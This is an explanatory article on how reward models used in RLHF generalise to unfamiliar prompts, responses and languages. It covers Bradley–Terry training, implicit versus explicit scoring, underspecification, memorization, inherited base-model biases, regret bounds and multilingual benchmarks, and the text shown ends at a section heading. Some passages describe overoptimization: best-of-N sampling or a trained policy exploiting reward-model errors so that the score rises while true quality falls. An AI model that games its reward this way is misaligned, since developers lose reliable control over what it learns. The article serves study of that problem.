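# How reward models behave on inputs outside their training distribution

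## What a reward model is and what counts as outside its training data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which developers treat as a measure of how good the response is. They use these numbers to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train OpenAI's ChatGPT and many later assistants. RLHF is useful because people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. The reward model learns from a collection of these choices and can then score far more answers than people could.

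The comparisons used to train a reward model cover a small part of the text it will later have to score. A model that is accurate on text similar to those comparisons may be less accurate on other text, and how much less depends partly on how it computes the score.

### From comparisons to one number

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer converts that state into probabilities for the next token. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*, developers usually replace the final layer with a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products. The head uses the hidden state at the last token, which the network computes from the prompt and the whole response.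 The output is a single score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x.

The training data consist of preference pairs. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To connect these choices with scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

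The logistic function σ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the preference probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.70. Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 100.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss do not change. The training signal does not change either. It pushes the preferred response's score up and the other score down with equal force (0.18 each way in this example), so it does not push both scores in the same direction.

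The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 100 to every score for questions about tax and subtracting 7 from every score for requests for poems would not change the loss on the whole dataset. Training therefore teaches the model differences between responses to the same prompt but does not fix the general level of scores for each prompt. A score of 3.1 for a tax answer and 4.6 for a poem does not mean that the poem is better. For two responses to the same prompt, the size of the gap does matter, since doubling it from 1.5 to 3.0 raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.82 to 0.95.

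Some researchers add a constraint on the overall level of the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, trains some of its models with an extra penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which draws their midpoint towards zero. The scores still don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms, because two excellent answers and two dreadful ones would both end up around zero. Other kinds of label do fix an absolute scale. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn from right-or-wrong labels on single answers, or from numerical ratings.

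### Other ways of producing a score

An implicit reward model needs no separate head. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs directly, and the trained model then defines a score through how much more likely it makes a response than a reference model does:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a scaling constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, just as the added 100 did. One can compute such a score from any tuned model if the model it was tuned from is also available. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) builds one from publicly released base and instruction-tuned models and uses it to detect machine-written text.

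A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas the standard design, an outcome reward model, scores only the whole solution. The labels for a process reward model record either whether a step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer, and the two can disagree.

A generative judge is a language model that writes out its evaluation, sometimes after working through a list of criteria called a rubric. Developers can take a grade from the text or use the model's confidence in its verdict as a score. For the second method, *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes asking the model which of two responses is better, then using the log-probability of the token "A" in the verdict as the first response's score. Writing the evaluation takes more time and computation than one pass through a linear head.

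### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) produces responses, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Guided decoding scores unfinished responses, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping generated examples that score well.

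The lack of a common scale affects some of these uses more than others. Best-of-N compares answers to one prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt makes no difference. The constant also cancels in group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes how the algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. Data filtering is affected more, because a rule such as "keep everything above 3.0" may keep mediocre answers to prompts whose scores run high and discard good answers to prompts whose scores run low.

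Automatic checks now replace reward models for some tasks. A few lines of code can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer or a program with a test suite, and this code isn't trained, so it has no training distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. It leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned rewards because most of what makes an answer helpful can't be checked automatically.

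The large developers' reports from 2026 fit that division, though they differ on which learned evaluator to use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks, aimed at instruction following and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run that sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained a chat specialist mainly by RLHF, using a generative judge that compared each response with a fixed answer from the open model Gemma 4 31B-it. The GLM-5 team combined rules, outcome reward models and generative judges. It found that the outcome models were efficient and low in noise but easier for the policy to exploit, while the judges were more robust but noisier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for hard-to-check tasks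 and used the policy as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

Some checks that look mechanical also rely on a learned model. When NVIDIA trained its reasoning specialist model on maths and science questions, a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked whether the answers were right.

### Accuracy, calibration and the two RewardBenches

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so scoring the preferred response 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher.

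Calibration, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each gap into a predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is better, and a calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where that probability is 0.80. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs. It assigns the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.9 on 60 pairs and is right on 48 of them (80%). On the other 40, it assigns a probability of 0.6 and is right on 24 (60%). Its accuracy is 72%, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

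A reward model can be well calibrated but inaccurate. If it gave nearly equal scores to every response, it would assign each response in a pair about a 0.5 probability of being better and be right about half the time. Its ECE would be near zero, but it would have no practical value.

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. *RewardBench* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 pairs of responses in four main sections, plus a larger set from older preference datasets that counts at half weight. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with 1,865 prompts. Outside the Ties section, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%.

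| Benchmark | Section | Size | The response that should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | The more thorough and correct answer to an open question |
| | Chat Hard | 456 | The answer that follows the instruction, against one that may look better |
| | Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request, or a reply to a harmless one with alarming words in it |
| | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics, against a flawed version |
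| | Prior Sets | about 17,200 | The annotators' choice in older datasets |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| | Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| | Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| | Safety | 450 | The reply that rightly complies or refuses |
| | Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the question |
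| | Ties | 102 | Any correct answer where several exist, such as a colour of the rainbow |

A model does well on the Ties section if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the score gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread in scores among the correct ones.

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are real user queries that had not been published before, and they were checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The original RewardBench mostly reused prompts from existing tests. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, but the drop can't be attributed entirely to unfamiliar prompts, because the correct answer now has to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the format alone could account for a drop of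 about that size.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark score predicts how well a reward model performs in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. Its correlation with results from reinforcement learning was much weaker.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

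An input is out of distribution for a reward model if its prompt or response is unlike those in the model's training data. In prompt shift, the question is unfamiliar because it is in another language, covers another subject, or is harder. In response shift, the answer is unfamiliar, though the question may be ordinary. For example, the answer may break off mid-sentence, run to ten times the usual length, or come from a much stronger model than any whose answers the annotators compared. Liu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for reasoning tasks. They find that reward models become less reliable when the domain or difficulty of the questions changes, and also when the format of the reasoning changes.

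Prompt shift and response shift often occur together, since a question in Swahili usually gets an answer in Swahili. An experimenter can isolate response shift by keeping the prompt and changing the answer, but isolating prompt shift is harder because the answer has to suit the new prompt.

Both kinds come in degrees. For a model trained on English chat, new questions from the same chat service are close to the training data, and legal drafting in Korean is far from it. There is no accepted threshold between near and far, and a person's sense of distance may not match distance in the network's hidden states.

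Reinforcement learning experiments by Malik and colleagues show that how well a reward model works depends heavily on the policy and prompts it is used with. They trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Decent reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had learned from similar prompts brought it to roughly the level of a DPO-trained version, which averaged 60.3 on the team's tests, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had learned only from a different collection of prompts, a clear case of prompt shift. They dropped further when the reward model was built on a different base model, even if it had a top benchmark score, and this second effect does not fit neatly under either label.

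Inputs also differ in how they came about. Some text is merely unfamiliar, such as a message a user happened to write in Korean, and nobody chose it for its score. A searched-for input is a response found by optimising against the score, whether through best-of-N, reinforcement learning or a deliberate attack. Search changes which errors appear. If a reward model gave an absurdly high score to one response in a thousand, the fault would barely affect the results of a test on random responses, but best-of-1,000 would include at least one such response 63% of the time and would then select it. Average accuracy on unfamiliar text therefore does not bound the error on text selected by search. Pushing the search far enough can make true quality fall while the score still rises, which is called overoptimization.

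### When the training data are unpublished

All of these definitions compare an input with the training data, which outsiders often cannot see. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the data behind some thirty reward models. Many entries name public datasets, but the entry for DeepSeek-GRM, a generative judge, begins with "in-house data". NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3.5 mentions newly collected preference data without describing its contents in detail. For models like these, an outside researcher who shows that a Korean legal question is unusual still cannot show that it is outside the training data.

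Publishing the preference pairs would reveal only part of what a reward model was trained on, because the model also inherits what its base model learned earlier. DeepSeek-V4's first training stage alone used more than 32 trillion tokens. A language that is missing from the preference pairs may be common in that earlier text. The base model's training also affects scores. On the maths section of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at maths, outperformed ones built on Llama models ten times the size. A generative judge that developers only prompt, with no further training, has no preference data, so "out of distribution" can refer only to the base model's training.

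A benchmark described as out-of-distribution may still contain data similar to what a particular model was trained on. Lambert and colleagues describe RewardBench as containing "out-of-distribution queries", but they ran more than 80 models on it, each with its own training history. ArmoRM, the open model at the top of their table, had trained on the Stanford Human Preferences data and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the benchmark's Prior Sets section includes test portions of both. ArmoRM still scored only 74.3% on that section, compared with 97.3% on Reasoning, probably because annotators disagree so often in some of these older datasets that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether the text was familiar to it, because label noise and question difficulty also affect the score.

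Some researchers train their own reward models on known data and hold back some kinds of input, so they can be more certain which inputs are outside the training data. Others change one thing about a response that a model scores correctly and measure how the score changes, which they can do even when only the developer knows what the model was trained on.

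## Why training leaves scores on unfamiliar text unsettled

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the score differences within the training pairs. Many scoring rules can produce the same differences on those pairs but very different ones on other text, a problem researchers call underspecification. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on other factors, including the random seed, how the model computes its score, and what its base model learned earlier.

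### Several rules can fit the same comparisons

Suppose a reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of two features, its quality and its length. In every training pair, the preferred response is one unit better and one unit longer than the other. In the new pair, shown in the last column, the first response is one unit worse and two units longer than the second.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score difference, training pairs | Score difference, new pair |
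|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| ½ | ½ | +1 | +0.5 |

All three models have a loss of 0.31 on every training pair, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. On the new pair, their predicted probabilities that the first response is preferred are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.62. More training pairs of the same kind would not help, and neither would a held-out test set of such pairs, because all three models would score 100% on it. Distinguishing the models requires pairs in which the better response is not the longer one.

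In this example, the starting weights determine which model training produces. Both features differ by the same amount in every pair, so each training step changes both weights equally and the gap between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.4 for quality and 0 for length, and training raises their sum to 1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the score difference for the new pair is −0.1. If they start at 0 and 0.4 instead, they end at 0.3 and 0.7, and the difference is +1.1, so the model trained on the same data has the opposite preference.

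The problem still appears in practice, even though real reward models have thousands of features and real preference data contain some pairs where a shorter answer wins. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), the source of the term "underspecification", includes a study of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. Copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed relied on particular shortcuts to very different degrees.

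Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward models in the same way. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed. They repeated this for several tasks and model sizes, and for each combination the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness in dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

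The models differed more when they were used to select responses. Given the same 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winners much lower scores than the model that had picked them did, so the disagreement does not look like a harmless choice between equally good candidates. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the winners higher scores than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the selecting model's errors. The gap did not disappear at the largest size.

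*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among ten reward models trained on the same data from one base model, Gemma-2B-IT. On each of the four main sections of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point gap between two responses means an 88% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Constant offsets between the models cannot explain all of the spread, because the variance remained substantial in a comparison that would have cancelled them.

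### What reward models memorise

Unlike the two-weight model, a large network can cope with a training pair that breaks its general rule by memorising that pair. It then fits the exception without changing how it scores new text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this by measuring counterfactual memorization, which compares how a reward model treats a pair when the pair is in its training data and when it is not:

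memorization = average P(y⁺ beats y⁻), trained on the pair − average P(y⁺ beats y⁻), not trained on the pair

If reward models trained on a pair give the right choice an average probability of 0.95, and those that never saw it give an average of 0.40, the pair's memorization is 0.55. A value near zero can mean that models get the pair right whether or not they trained on it, or that they get it wrong in both cases, so the team also examined the two averages separately.

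They used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from users in 38 countries, who rated responses on a scale from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has about 137,000 pairs, with all responses written by a single model. For each dataset, they trained reward models on 25 different subsets, using the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They split the data by user so that no model could learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

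The team then recorded 84 features of every response, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' own information about users and models. A small neural network learned to predict the memorization measures from the differences between the two responses. It explained between a third and two thirds of the variation, depending on the measure and dataset.

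Much of the memorization was of easy pairs. When a user strongly preferred one response, training on that pair greatly raised the probability of the right choice, but the strength of the preference was a poor predictor of how well models did on pairs they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the loss encourages this, since a model can safely lower it by widening the gap between responses in pairs it already ranks correctly. They would prefer models to memorize close or controversial cases and handle obvious ones with general rules. In the PRISM runs, the users' ratings were also part of the training objective, which may have strengthened the effect, but the Community runs showed the same pattern without such ratings.

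The reward models also memorised details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models' input didn't include the language models' names, but they could detect each model's style. They learned to score some models' answers higher, and memorised many of the cases where a user had chosen the other answer. In Community, they memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people, so the data can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment. The team found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, and it is unclear which features of the pairs the reward models were using.

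On pairs they had not seen, the reward models relied heavily on simple cues, and tended to favour responses that were longer and more complex, or that complied with the request. They did well on unseen pairs where the preferred response had these features, but got exceptions right only after training on them. In PRISM, the preferred response in heavily memorised pairs was often short, sometimes a single word. A reward model can therefore rank short preferred responses correctly in its training data and still score a short, correct answer to a new question too low.

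The team trained small models for three epochs (passes through the data), although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. They did this to make memorization easier to study, but it probably produced more of it than a normal training run would. Training only about 2% of the parameters, to save computation, probably reduced memorization. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, but the team draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. The estimates for unseen pairs are noisy because only five runs omitted each pair. The feature analysis finds associations, so it cannot prove that a cue causes a score. The unseen pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so they are a mild test of unfamiliar text.

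### Why implicit reward models generalise differently

An implicit reward model and an explicit one, which has a linear head, can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet they behave differently on new text. Lin, Seto and colleagues compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), using base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. In three of their five settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. In the fourth, they kept the prompts but had different models write the responses, and in the fifth, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

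On familiar data, explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that, across the five settings, the accuracy of implicit models fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit model doesn't need to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. One proposed explanation had been that it must learn both, which would be harder, because its score comes from the probability it gives to a response. But an implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), where β is the scaling constant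 in the implicit score. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer would need to rise to only 2.7 in a billion.

One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, although they could not produce any valid routes themselves. Explicit models reached 98.0% accuracy.

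Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact tokens in a response. They worked out how one training step on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, h is the hidden state at the end of the response, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The new response's score rises if its hidden state has a larger dot product with the preferred response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response can rise even if the two share no words.

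For an implicit model, the change in score is a sum over all pairings of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each pairing has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is positive when a token in the new response matches one in the preferred response. It is likely to be negative when the tokens differ but would suit the same position, because next-token probabilities must add up to one. Making "Yes" more likely therefore tends to make "Certainly" less likely. As a result, training on an answer can lower the score of another answer that means the same thing.

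In a simplified case, an implicit model provably learns nothing about new tokens. Every response is one token long, the hidden states are fixed, and both types of model can fit the training data perfectly. Each training step then changes the output weights of only the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so their scores tie and accuracy stays at 50%. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in the same way as in the training data.

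A controlled experiment with longer responses found a stronger effect. The researchers took prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Explicit and implicit models both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. The implicit models almost always ranked disagreement above agreement, as negative coefficients would predict. The researchers trained all the parameters, so the effect does not depend on keeping the hidden states fixed.

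The team then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (maths solutions).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
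| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the kind of task did not. After training on chat, however, they did about ten points better on maths and code. Token-level cues can't explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. Lin and colleagues' experiments didn't include maths or code, only chat, instruction following and summarisation. The evidence favours explicit models on these familiar kinds of task, but it doesn't show that they are better on unfamiliar text in general.

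### What the base model contributes

In the two-weight example, the starting weights determined what the training data left open. A real reward model starts from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured some of what reward models inherit from their base models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. The question has no correct answer, and ordinary preference data probably give little guidance on it.

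The team studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value, agency (individual achievement, with words like "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based ones.

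Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so this comparison alone can't show what caused the difference. The team found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, including in versions without instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings, and scored the vocabulary again after every 1,000 training steps.

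A Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. The gap between their scores was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Training brought the models closer by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for some agency words and the Llama-based model's scores for some communion words. Since the data and settings were the same, the remaining gap must come from the base models.

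More preference data reduced the gap. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. That number may not apply to other models or values. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training was designed to preserve some of the base models' abilities and may have preserved their biases too.

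These experiments tested one-word answers, which make it possible to check the whole vocabulary but are unlike most of what a reward model scores. Christian and colleagues had earlier found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. The experiments show that two developers could use the same preference data and get reward models with different values, but not how much the gap would affect the score of a full-length answer about, say, a career decision.

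### Low training error and high regret

Whether a large dataset makes all of these effects small depends on which responses it covers. Theorists measure the harm from a poor reward model by its regret, which is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the policy chosen using the learned scores.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons and d features, the error in the learned weights θ̂ is, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ here is a small chance of failure),

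‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ* is the true set of weights and C is a constant. The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the subscript Σ means that the bound measures error only in the directions along which the training pairs differ. In the two-weight example, suppose that only quality matters, so the true weights are 1 and 0, and the model learns 0 and 1. Quality and length never come apart in the data, so by this measure the error is exactly zero. The model still gets the score difference on the new pair wrong by 3 points.

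Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one has an expected regret of at least 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons. If a cautious method lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the data to cover the responses that the best policy would choose.

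Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data distribution. If that distribution gives some probability to every possible input, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But how small the error must be depends on the distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there are distributions where a reward model stays within that error and still leads to a policy with high regret. This can happen when the data give very little probability to what a bad policy would do. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

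As with best-of-1,000 sampling, a rare, overrated response barely affects the average error but can become the one the policy always gives. If the response makes up one millionth of the data and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, with all other scores exact, the average error is 0.00001. A language model can produce so many responses that almost all of them have a tiny probability in any dataset. Guaranteeing that the policy won't settle on an overrated one may therefore require an average error far lower than a developer could achieve or measure.

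Two later results apply to methods that choose among a language model's responses without retraining it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that if true rewards have no upper bound, regret can grow without limit even as the error on pairs of responses approaches zero. The proof uses a reward model that gives the same top score to a small group of responses. A selection method then has no basis for choosing within the group, and may rarely choose the responses that hold the true value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that for any method there are cases where regret is at least an amount set by the reward model's error and by coverage, meaning how well the starting language model's own outputs cover the good responses.

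All of these proofs show that bad cases exist, and several construct them on purpose. They rule out a general guarantee based on average error alone, but they don't show how often a real reward model fails or on which kinds of text.

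## Unfamiliar prompts, languages and wording

Researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, made an early attempt to measure how a real reward model handles unfamiliar text. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested one reward model, which the OpenAssistant project had built on a small language model called DeBERTa-v3-large. Its training data included human choices between English summaries. The team first tested it on pairs of the same kind, then used translation software to put the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German, so that they could compare the effects of changing each.

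| Text to summarise (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages, which gave similar results. When everything was translated, accuracy was 63.5% in German and 65.3% in Spanish.

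Translating the prompts lowered expected calibration error (ECE). If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 87% for the all-English pairs. On that assumption, translating the prompts cut accuracy by two points and confidence by nearly six, which narrowed the gap between them, while translating the summaries cut accuracy by almost seven points but confidence by only one.

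LeVine and colleagues then varied the distance from the training data in small steps, by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. At a 25% chance per word, a question about whether a relationship could be fixed became one about whether "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". As they scrambled more of the words in the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so ECE rose. With heavier scrambling, confidence dropped quickly to nearer the level of accuracy, and ECE ended lower than on untouched text. That low ECE has little practical value, because the model is often wrong and its confidence is low. Scrambling the prompts had much less effect, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the team expected. Translated text gave results like those for text with about 15% of its words scrambled, a level at which the model is overconfident.

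These results come from one small, old model and one task. LeVine and colleagues point out that scrambled words don't represent any real shift, and that the annotators' choice may no longer hold once both summaries are close to nonsense. Translation raises a milder form of this doubt about the annotators' choice, because they compared the English summaries and the translation software may have lost whatever made one of them better.

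### Accuracy in other languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate the RewardBench pairs into 23 languages, removed pairs that translated badly or depended on English-specific ideas, and tested about two dozen reward models on the rest. Generative judges scored 3% lower on average than in English. Models with a linear head and implicit reward models both scored more than 8% lower, and the worst of them more than 13% lower.

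Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on Chat, 5.6 on Chat Hard, 6.0 on Safety and 2.3 on Reasoning. Reasoning probably fell least because much of a program or a derivation looks the same in any language. The Chat losses varied widely between models. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, lost 1.6 points, while URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a model with a linear head, lost 20.8. URM's overall accuracy was 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Across all models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), and it tended to be higher in languages with more text available for training.

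Some of this loss comes from the translation. Accuracy in the same languages was one to three points lower when the team used a weaker translation program. Native speakers also checked a sample of pairs in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. They initially agreed with the original English label on 80 to 87% of the pairs, and on 94 to 98% after the team filtered the pairs and corrected annotation mistakes.

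All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, reports that the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the models in the original comparison. The newer model may be better in every language, including English, so this result doesn't show that the gap with English has closed.

Judge models grade more accurately in languages other than English when they are trained on more languages or start from a base model that knows the language being graded. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how well grades from 8-billion-parameter judges correlated with reference grades. A judge trained only in English scored 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. Multilingual training raised the Basque correlation to 0.76 but lowered the English one to 0.80. English-only training also reached 0.77 in Basque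 when it started from Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 72 languages. On multilingual benchmarks, these judges beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model up to nine times their size.

### The same answer scores higher in Hindi

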